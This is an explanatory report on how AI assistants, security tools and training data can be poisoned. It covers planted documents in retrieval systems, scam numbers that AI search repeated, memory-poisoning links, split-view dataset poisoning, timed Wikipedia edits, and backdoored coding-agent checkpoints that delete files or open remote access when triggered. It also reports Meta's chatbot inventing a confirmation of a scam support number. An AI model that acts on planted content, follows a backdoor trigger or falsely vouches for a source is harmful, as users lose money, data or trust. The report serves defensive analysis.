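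The researchers told ChatGPT to provide a number and didn't give it the option of calling an advisory false. The test therefore shows what can happen when a tool has to fill in a form, but it isn't a good measure of how well ChatGPT would detect fakes if asked. The same problem could arise in a product that requires its model to fill in a field for every report. A real catalogue number would also make an invented report look more credible to the next reader.

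An attacker may be able to do damage by changing a few words of an existing description. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025) describes an attack on an assistant that analyses network attacks. The researchers first trained a separate classifier to name attacks from their descriptions, which it did with 97% accuracy. They then replaced words in the descriptions to mislead it. The description of port scanning, in which someone probes a network for openings, needed only five substitutions.

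### Errors without an attacker

Security assistants already have trouble with conflicting information, so a planted report can more easily mislead them. Meng and colleagues tested both general-purpose models (including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5) and security-specific models on tasks ranging from interpreting suspicious network activity to recommending fixes. The researchers sorted the failures by cause, with people checking the categories, and calculated how common each cause was across the dataset.

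| Cause of failure | General-purpose models | Security agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory knowledge, all types | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Of which: conflicting reports about an attack | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Unfamiliar patterns in emerging threats | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Indicators that attackers reused deliberately | 2.8% | 0.9% |

One case can have several causes, so the rows can't be added together. Most of these conflicts arise naturally, for example when an old report and a new one disagree. Deliberately reused indicators, the category closest to planted evidence, caused few failures. The study shows that conflicting reports and new threats, the two conditions that favour an attacker, are already major sources of error, but it doesn't measure how often poisoning would succeed.

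The models did better at judging sources than at detecting deliberate deception. GPT-5 scored 0.91 at rating how reliable sources are, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68, on a separate 0-to-1 scale, at recognising false flags, which are clues that attackers leave to implicate someone else. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 scored about 0.5 on false flags.

Even a single accurate report can mislead a model. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) explains that reports on an attack often mention other groups that have used the same method, or other methods the same group has used. Models confuse this background with facts about the attack. An attacker might exploit this by writing a report that contains only true statements but surrounds the important facts with misleading background.

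### When an agent searches in several steps

The attacks so far assume that a tool searches once and then answers, but threat research usually takes many searches. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Microsoft. A program collects articles, and analysts decide which deserve attention. They then follow an article's links, write new search queries based on it and add what they find to a draft. They stop when further searches turn up nothing important.

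If an agent takes over this work, one false article can affect every later step. Suppose an article blames an outage on a program called Larkspur, a name its author made up. The agent searches for "Larkspur" and finds only pages by the same author, because nobody else uses the name. Those pages meet the retrieval condition without competing with genuine ones. They also agree with the first article, so the claim appears to have several sources when all of them come from one person.

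Jia and colleagues warn that a poisoned document found early can steer later searches towards more poisoned documents. However, an experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that searching in steps can make an attack less effective. They tested the PoisonedRAG attack on an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for a system that searched once.

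A likely reason is that the agent wrote its own search queries, while the planted texts matched only the original question. Extra searches also gave it more chances to find correct information. But the researchers hadn't planted texts for the queries that a false article would prompt, so the experiment doesn't test an attack like the Larkspur one.

Microsoft's benchmark suggests that current models would be poor at stopping such a chain early. Chen, Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models trained further on threat intelligence. When choosing articles to investigate, the models found most of the useful ones but also accepted many that experts had rejected. They also struggled to tell correct information from incorrect. In the search stage, agents score higher for finding pages with valuable details missing from the first article. A fabricated report can easily supply new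 details, so an agent tuned only for this score might collect more false material. The researchers recommend checking models' work against trusted databases and involving human experts.

### How realistic are the tests?

All the attacks described here were experiments, and their success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting a text into the collection. It is easier to add a text to an open threat feed than to a vendor's private, reviewed library.

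Some collections were also unrealistically small. In Lu and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, the system searched only 115 to 127 genuine passages plus 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the collection was poisoned. The attack succeeded least often on MS-MARCO, where there were 9,139 genuine passages and only about 1% of the collection was planted. The question sets differ in other ways, so size may not be the only reason. Each result also comes from a single run of 100 questions, so the margin of error is roughly six to ten percentage points. Small collections are less of a concern for PoisonedRAG because Zou and colleagues searched millions of texts.

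The attackers also knew the questions in advance. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after planting the texts, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. The subject of a security question is often easy to guess. Once a vulnerability has a name or number, many customers will ask whether it affects them and how to fix it. An attacker who invents a threat can also choose its name.

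Most of the test questions had well-known answers that a model may have learned in training, such as the release date of a phone. This knowledge sometimes protected the model. In one failed attack, GPT-3.5 read a planted text that gave a chemical a new name, but it answered with the usual name, which the text also mentioned. A model would have no such knowledge of a new threat, so the tests may underestimate the danger in this respect.

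The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and it is unclear whether newer ones would resist better. CorruptRAG worked 7 to 14 percentage points less often on GPT-4o than on the smaller GPT-4o mini. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that InceptionRAG was more effective against larger models, probably because those models are better at combining separate facts. A stronger model might therefore reject a crude false claim but still reach a false conclusion if an attacker splits it between two documents.

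## Do consumer assistants repeat planted information about what is safe?

Consumer AI search tools have repeated planted information, giving people fake login pages and scammers' phone numbers. Scammers charged at least one caller's credit card as a result. How often this happens is much less clear. Some of the best-known figures count every kind of wrong answer, including addresses the model made up.

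### Login addresses

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test by Netcraft, a company that finds fraudulent websites and has them taken down. Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, wording the questions as a customer might, for example by mentioning a lost bookmark. Over several rounds, the models named 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered or had no active content.

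Netcraft counted distinct domains rather than answers, so its figures don't support its conclusion that over a third of people who ask for a login page this way could end up on a site that isn't the brand's. Suppose 100 people ask for one bank's login page, and the model gives 95 of them the right address and each of the other five a different wrong one. Five of the six domains it named are wrong, but it misdirected only 5% of the people.

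Netcraft treats the wrong addresses as made up by the model, although a few may be old addresses that the brands have dropped. An unregistered address is harmless until a criminal buys it and builds a fake login page there. Netcraft argues that brands can't prevent this by buying the addresses first, because models will keep generating new ones. The model gave wrong addresses more often for regional banks and credit unions than for global companies, probably because the training data contains less about them.

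Netcraft also found a case that did involve a planted page. When someone asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the login address of the US bank Wells Fargo, the top link led to a copy of the bank's site on Google's free hosting service, and the real site appeared further down. An error rate can't be estimated from this single observation. Netcraft reports no response from OpenAI or Perplexity.

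Another planted item was a fake programming interface for the Solana cryptocurrency network. It sent users' payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories under invented identities. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the code into their own projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. That doesn't prove that an assistant recommended the code, since a programmer could have found the tutorials through an ordinary search.

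### Support numbers

The evidence of planting is stronger for phone numbers. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that an AI assistant gave the number of a scam call centre when asked for the official Emirates reservations number. The assistant gave the same number for booking a British Airways flight. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, along with booking instructions.

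The scammers had put the numbers in documents on hacked government and university websites, and in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. They often used a question-and-answer format that closely matched what a traveller would ask, which makes a lookup tool more likely to retrieve the planted text. Aurascape's lead researcher said the model had not made up the number. In several other tests, the assistants gave the right number but drew on pages that also contained scam numbers. Aurascape published case studies but no overall rate.

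The technology site Gizmodo identified the assistant as Perplexity but could not reproduce the fault. Perplexity now declined to give any number for Emirates, even when pressed, and referred the reporter to the airline's website. The refusal may have been a response to Aurascape's findings. It is safe but less useful to a stranded traveller.

Android Authority describes two real-world cases. Alex Rivlin, a business owner, called a number from an AI Overview to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise. Rivlin gave a credit card number to the person who answered, and unauthorised charges followed. Another user received a scam number after searching for how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking. Android Authority does not trace either number to a particular page, but a model is very unlikely to invent a number that scammers happen to answer.

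A chatbot can also invent support for planted information. *Man caught in scam* (Willison, 2024) describes a man who found a supposed Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was genuine. Scammers had put the number online, but the chatbot made up a confirmation and added that Meta itself listed the number.

To find out how common wrong numbers are, a marketing agency put 178 questions about companies' phone numbers to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports the results:

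| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that included a phone number | 91% |
| Numbers that matched the company's customer service page | 64% |
| Numbers that appeared on the page the AI product cited | 93% |
| Citations that led to sites not owned by the company | 59% |

The title overstates the problem, because a number missing from the customer service page may still be genuine. The hotel group IHG, for example, has several numbers. Seer also gives scores for individual products, from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. These must use a different measure from the 64% average, which is lower than all of them. Seer, an agency that sells help with appearing in AI answers, doesn't report how many numbers belonged to scammers.

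The most informative figure here, 93%, suggests that these products mostly copy phone numbers from web pages rather than invent them. Many of those pages are on directories and complaint sites, where outsiders may be able to post.

### One invented web page

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how little planted material an attacker needs. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published one article on a personal website with few visitors. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put Germain first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the ranking as fact.

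Germain published a similar article about traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the host searched for the subject, and Google's AI Overview named two of the invented officers.

These were easy targets because no genuine page answered either question. A large bank's login page is a harder target because many pages give the correct address. One planted page also isn't always enough. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to imitate the trick with an article claiming victory in a later contest, but the AI tool still named Germain. By then, Germain's claim also appeared in several blog posts and in a BBC article that called it false. Germain thinks the tool kept naming him because of this extra coverage. If so, exposing the lie helped to keep the tool repeating it.

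Businesses use the same method for profit. Germain found AI answers that described a medical product using a fake study the product's company had put online, and others that drew financial advice from sponsored articles. Germain also mentions a study of searches for the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first in about 44% of cases.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. In May 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Google's spam policies now explicitly covered attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to Gizmodo, Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. The penalty threatens a business that depends on its own website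 more than it threatens scammers who post on a hacked university site, because the scammers lose little if Google demotes that site.

Planted information is also still hard to detect. *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*, an article by the marketing agency Truelogic, describes a Cornell Tech study of AI research agents. In the study, 13 planted words were enough to put a recommendation into 38% to 51% of the agents' sessions, and the researchers found no reliable way to prevent this without making the results worse for users.

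### Instructions saved in memory

A planted web page affects an answer only when the tool retrieves it. Memory poisoning, which plants false entries in an assistant's saved memory, can affect later conversations about other pages.

In the cases Microsoft found, the link with the ready-made request was often behind a button that offered to summarise an article with AI. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the website as a trusted source. If the assistant saved this, the entry looked like the user's own preference. If the user asked weeks later which investment service is safe, the software would supply the saved entry to the model along with the question.

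All the businesses were real companies, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One was a security vendor that wanted assistants to remember it as an authority on security. One request promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website, and some tried to store whole passages of advertising. This takes little skill, because free software adds the buttons to a website. Its promoters advertise it as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

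Even an honest company can create a risk by asking an assistant to trust its site. Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there. A scammer could then benefit from an entry that someone else planted.

Microsoft counted attempts, mostly from links in email traffic, and doesn't say how many changed an assistant's memory or a later answer. It lists protections in its own assistant, Copilot, including filters for known attacks, separation of users' instructions from outside content, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. Its researchers could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. But without a success rate for the 50 prompts Microsoft found, customers can't tell how well the protections work.

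Researchers were still warning about the method in late 2026. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that attackers can use it to make AI agents produce false information. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told O'Flaherty that a prompt injection typically stops working when the conversation ends, but an assistant may act on a planted memory weeks later. By then, the user may no longer connect the bad advice with the link.

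### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots through web pages concerns political news. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network was writing more for AI systems than for human readers. They tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48% of answers, and 18% were inconclusive.

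*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. It distinguishes grooming, in which someone floods the web with false claims so that chatbots will learn or retrieve them, from data voids, which are topics that reputable sources have barely covered. In a data void, a chatbot may cite a poor source because it can't find a better one.

In April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok through their public websites. They asked each chatbot every prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda presented the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third treated Pravda as one side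 in a set of conflicting reports.

The citations came from only some of the prompts:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Closely matched to obscure Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would appear in response to all kinds of prompts. The sites appeared only for narrow questions, so the researchers attribute their appearance to data voids.

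This is good evidence against the idea that Pravda has broadly changed what chatbots say. It is weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because chatbots are most likely to use a planted page when few other pages cover the topic. If an attacker invents a story and a chatbot cites the attacker's page about it, the citation can be explained by both the lack of other sources and deliberate planting. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that have spread widely online and others to direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

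The two teams also disagree about how often chatbots repeat the claims. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its rules for judging answers, chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as false. The last criticism is hard to assess. NewsGuard's results have a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders can't check how it sorted individual answers without its rules.

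The choice of questions doesn't fully explain the gap either. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 13%, still far below 33%. The teams tested different sets of chatbots, and the academic study used only 13 prompts on a single day, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for chatbots in general.

The data-void explanation is not very reassuring for someone checking whether a message or website is safe. A scam that began yesterday is a data void, and so, to a lesser degree, is a small credit union's support number. Chatbots are least dependable on such questions, even when no one has planted a false answer.

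### Scam checkers

Products built to detect scams might do better than general chatbots, but the available tests measure ordinary mistakes, not the effects of planted information. KSL's *We tested 4 popular scam-detection apps. Here's what actually worked* reports a small trial by a Utah newsroom and a security consultant. Only Norton Genie flagged their fraudulent email, while McAfee Scam Detector, Trend Micro ScamCheck and Bitdefender Scamio accepted it. All four recognised a fake bank call from a description, but ScamCheck also labelled a genuine Amazon order confirmation as a scam. Nobody had tampered with the apps' data, and the trial used too few messages to rank the products.

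A larger test in early 2026 covered products from six vendors. The test plan, Artifact Security's *Scam & Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026), lists the current scam checkers from Norton, McAfee, Bitdefender, Trend Micro and Malwarebytes, and F-Secure's security suite. The scenarios include deepfake impersonation, false job offers, romance scams and fraudulent shops. None involves a false record in the vendor's database, a web page planted to make a scam look legitimate, or a poisoned memory, so a product could do well in this test and still be easy to poison.

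The lab paid for the test itself, but it sells the use of its reports and awards, and vendors could opt out of publication. Vendors pay for other tests. AV-Comparatives' *Single Product Tests and Reviews* lists a 2026 test of ScamCheck that Trend Micro commissioned and a 2025 test of Scam Detector that McAfee commissioned.

Vendors' announcements explain what a checker does, but don't always explain where its verdicts come from. In March 2026, Norton promoted a version of Genie inside ChatGPT that checks messages, emails, links and images, and pointed to certification of its products by independent organisations such as AV-TEST. Customers cannot judge the risk of poisoning from a good detection score alone. They would also need to know who supplies the vendor's scam reports, whether users' own reports can change a verdict, and how quickly the vendor withdraws a false record.

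Updates make it harder to tell whether planted data caused a verdict. Artifact Security let products update before each scenario, which is fair because customers' products update too, and planned to record software version numbers. But a version number may not identify the threat data behind a verdict, especially when the product looks up that data online. If a checker approved a fraudulent shop on Monday and blocked it on Tuesday, the version number alone might not show whether the vendor had corrected a planted record or learned about a new scam.

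## What happens once a compromised source has been copied?

A false entry can stay in use long after its source withdraws it. A tool that looks the entry up each time stops using it as soon as the source removes it. But a stored copy stays wrong until somebody refreshes it, and a trained model may stay wrong until its owner retrains or replaces it. Copying also makes one mistake look like several independent reports.

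### One false entry and its copies

Suppose a scammer adds a fake parcel company to a public list of trustworthy websites on day 0. By day 10, several other products have copied the list. On day 11, the list's owner notices the entry and removes it.

| Copy | When it is wrong | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| An app that checks the list online for every question | Days 0 to 11 | The removal at the source |
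| An app that downloads the list every 30 days, most recently on day 10 | Days 10 to 40 | The next download |
| An archive that keeps the day-10 version | From day 10 | Nothing, because an archive is supposed to stay unchanged |
| A rival list that added the entry as its own on day 10 | From day 10 | Its owner, if somebody reports the error |
| A classifier that learned from the day-10 version, released on day 20 | From day 20 | Retraining or a new model |

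The live lookup is the first to go wrong and the first to recover. The app with the monthly download avoids the error for the first ten days because it still has the old list, but it then repeats the error for 29 days after the source has fixed it. Downloading daily would cut that delay to at most a day, but the app would then be certain to pick up an entry that lasts 11 days. With a monthly download at a random time, the chance is 11 in 30, or about 37%.

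The effect on the classifier is harder to predict, because one entry among millions may not change it. An assistant's saved memory is also a copy, and it doesn't update when its source changes.

The rival list can even return the error to the original list. If the original imports new entries from its rival on day 15, the fake company reappears, and its presence on both lists looks like confirmation.

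### Buying expired web addresses

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) gave the standard account of how an outsider can exploit copying. To avoid storage costs and problems with privacy and copyright, the makers of many large picture collections publish only a list of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, and the picture at an address may have changed since the makers saw it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

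The attacker needs control of some of the addresses, and the easiest way to get it is to buy domain names that their owners have stopped paying for. The attacker can then put any picture at those addresses. The captions stay the same, and the attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the collection.

In 2023, $60 a year would have bought enough web domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, the smaller one, that is about 40,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues replaced just 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wished in 60% of cases. In a separate test, the same number of replacements made a safety filter wrongly block a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. These attacks needed pictures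 with suitable captions, so the researchers budgeted $1,000 for the domains.

Older collections have more expired addresses, and the three oldest that the team studied are collections of faces:

| Face dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
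| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |

New collections aren't safe either. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting them and some domains had lapsed during that time.

In a face dataset, each address comes with a person's name. An attacker who swaps the picture at that address puts a stranger's face under that name, which has the same effect as a false label. Chen, Liu and colleagues needed only about 50 falsely labelled pictures to plant a backdoor in their face model. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled about 190 pictures in PubFig or 4,400 in VGG Face. But those pictures probably show many different people, so the attacker might not get 50 under the name they want. Carlini and colleagues didn't examine which commercial face checks, if any,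 were trained on these collections.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded the old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of pictures. About 15 million requests arrived each month. Most very likely came from a popular program for downloading such datasets, but others came from ordinary visitors and web crawlers. To exclude these, the researchers counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in a dataset and at least half of its requests were for such pictures. They still counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The paper gives the monitoring period as six months in one place and twelve in another, so the monthly rate is uncertain.

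The team found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. It looked for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In one dataset of about 3 million pictures, only one domain matched, and its new owner was a speculator who had replaced the pictures with advertisements. In LAION-400M, the team checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and found nothing malicious. This makes a large attack on those two datasets unlikely, but the search could have missed a small one and covered downloads only up to 2022.

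Since the team warned them, the maintainers of six of the datasets have published hashes, which are digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. The team also added a hash check to the most widely used download program. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes, though almost none of the download programs people used for those datasets checked them. Hashes also can't help a company that trained its model on a bad download years ago.

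### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The other attack needs control of a page for only a few minutes. Developers who train language models on Wikipedia usually use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces twice a month, rather than the live site. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, an early language model.

Wikipedia volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, but some last much longer, which raises the average to about 2.5 hours. With two snapshots a month, an edit made at a random time would have less than a 1% chance of ending up in one. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can improve those odds by timing the edit. The snapshot program takes nearly a day to copy the articles, and it works in a fixed order and at much the same speed each time. An attacker can therefore use one snapshot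 to predict when the next will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and make the edit shortly before then. The edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live article minutes later.

The researchers estimate that 6.5% of such edits would get into an English Wikipedia snapshot. They made no edits themselves and calculated the figure from 18 months of past edits and corrections. The estimate ignores bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would stop an attacker from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia. But it also assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a single subject could try again at the next snapshot. Estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of these editions were easier to poison than the English one. Models for those languages also tend to depend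 more on Wikipedia.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in a random order or delaying before each snapshot becomes final, but they don't report whether Wikipedia adopted either.

### Antivirus companies that copied each other

Security products also copy from each other. In a 2010 experiment, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky made 20 harmless programs, set its own product to report ten of them as malware, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal, which shares files and verdicts with antivirus companies. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the same ten.

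ESET, a competitor that had not copied the verdicts, criticised the experiment on its WeLiveSecurity website. It pointed out that 14 was a maximum, and that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one company had called the files merely suspicious, and only in its online scanner. A company might also flag a file briefly because of another company's reputation, then withdraw the verdict after its own analysts examined the file. VirusTotal shows only what the engines report at one moment, and often runs them with different settings from those on a customer's computer.

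These objections weaken the headline number but not the main finding. ESET itself warned that if companies added detections without checking the files, a false alarm could spread through the industry very quickly. At least two products reportedly went on to flag a different harmless program, apparently because its maker had built it with the same software and settings as Kaspersky's files. If so, the false verdicts had turned into a general rule that would have remained even if the ten original detections were deleted.

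Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, later ran a test without planting a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were clean. Seven products immediately flagged them. A week later, half of the antivirus products did, although Dr.Web itself never had. The increase suggests copying. But Sharov was recalling the test more than three years later, and some products may have made the same mistake independently.

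Companies have good reason to share verdicts on files. ESET said that its industry had to automate as much as it could because tens of thousands of new samples arrived each day. A trusted competitor's warning can also protect customers before anyone has analysed the file. But an attacker can deliberately use the same sharing to spread a false verdict.

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly tricking competitors, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files over more than ten years. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the claim, engineers added bad code to common PC files and uploaded them anonymously to VirusTotal so that competitors' products would treat the genuine files as dangerous. The alleged method resembles the label spoofing that Lan and colleagues later tested on Android apps. Kaspersky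 called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said its only such experiment was the public one in 2010.

Somebody did carry out attacks of this kind, but no published evidence settles who was responsible. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that in 2012 an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. Reuters adds that Kaspersky's product wrongly flagged files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming service Steam. A manager at Symantec, another competitor, said that his company had investigated the attacks without finding the culprit, and that it did not suspect Kaspersky.

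A vendor's admission that its product gave wrong verdicts is better evidence of harm to real products than the ransomware and Gmail cases. None of these accounts shows whether a trained model learned from the false verdicts or whether analysts and automatic rules copied them.

Copying may have declined since. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products, told SecurityWeek in 2015 that false alarms used to spread quickly between products but had done so much less in the previous year or two. VirusTotal had also begun to label files from major software makers so antivirus companies could ignore mistaken verdicts on them. The labels help large companies like Microsoft more than small developers with little-known programs.

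### Why counting agreement misleads

If fourteen companies copy one verdict on a file, their agreement adds no evidence unless they also checked the file themselves.

A simplified calculation shows how much copying can affect training labels. Suppose 70 antivirus engines each wrongly flag one harmless file in 100, and their mistakes are independent. About seven harmless files in 10,000 will then get five or more detections, the threshold Joyce and colleagues used to label a file malicious. Now suppose fourteen of the engines copy a fifteenth. Every mistake by that engine produces 15 detections, so at least 100 harmless files in 10,000 reach the threshold. The false-label rate rises about fourteenfold, even though each engine still wrongly flags only one harmless file in 100.

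In practice, companies copy some verdicts and check others. If n equally accurate sources make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. When ρ is 0, fourteen sources count as fourteen. At 0.2 they are worth about four, at 0.5 about two, and at 1 they are worth one.

Joyce and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring engines with known business ties, but unrelated companies can also copy each other. Their 30-day wait before the final scan gives companies time to correct early mistakes, but it also gives false verdicts time to spread, since copying took no more than ten days in Kaspersky's experiment.

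Tools that look things up face the same difficulty, because five directory sites that list the same support number may all have copied it from one post by a scammer.

### Poisoned checkpoints

Companies also copy whole models. If several vendors build on the same faulty checkpoint, their products may make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. The publisher can delete the original file, but not the copies that others have downloaded.

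In November 2026, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security teams, warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make AI coding agents run an attacker's commands on a user's computer. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that planted backdoors in two open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. When the agent came across the trigger in its work, it ran planted commands that deleted files, leaked the user's activity or opened the computer to outside control.

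The backdoor worked in up to 96.2% of tests, but it needed far more poison than the attacks on training data described earlier. On software projects unlike those in the training data, it failed in every test when there was one poisoned example or fewer for every ten ordinary ones, and worked in 84% to 95% of tests when there was one for every two. The attacker in this case trains the model, so they can use as much poison as necessary and only have to persuade others to download the result.

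Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers briefly trained them further with rewards for solving tasks. The backdoor had lowered the smaller model's score on one benchmark from 31.0% to 24.1%, and the extra training raised it to 35.6%. The recovery was incomplete on the other benchmark and for the larger model. But the backdoor remained about as effective in both models, so this kind of improvement doesn't assure a buyer that a model is clean.

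The attacker cannot choose which agent program a victim will use. The researchers planted the backdoor with Claude Code, where it worked in 97% of tests on the smaller model. Copying the model into a different program weakened the attack but did not stop it, as the backdoor still worked in 74% of tests in Pi and 37% in OpenAI's Codex. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, also notes that backdoors in pretrained models can survive when others adapt those models.

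An attacker may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers planted by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small calculating units of a model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the method, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits.

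All of these were experiments. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes a real case of a different kind, known as nullifAI. Somebody uploaded model files containing ordinary malicious code to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the code could run when a user loaded the files. A safer file format prevents that, but it doesn't address harmful behaviour that a model has learned.

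### Training data written by other models

Poison might also spread when one model writes the training data for another. Developers often do this because it is cheaper than paying people to write examples. If the first model (the teacher) has a backdoor, the second (the student) could in principle inherit it.

Ordinary poison seems to spread poorly from a teacher model to student models trained on its output. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that less than 0.1% of the training data written by poisoned teachers contained the poisoned content, even when 40% of the teacher's own training data was poisoned. Developers ask the teacher ordinary questions, which rarely bring out the planted behaviour. The paper therefore concludes that student models are unlikely to be affected, but it also presents an attack designed to spread.

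A low percentage is not quite as reassuring as it sounds, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Even 0.1% of a million samples is 1,000. The true figure may be much lower, and the samples would also need to contain both the trigger and the planted response for the attack to work.

A student model can also pick up a trait that isn't visible in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls, then had it generate only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also developed the preference. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

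The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same original model, perhaps because they started with the same parameters. Nature Asia adds that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Its experiments were limited to open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if the paper is right, the risk would remain for developers who use LoRA, as Syros and colleagues did to plant their backdoors.

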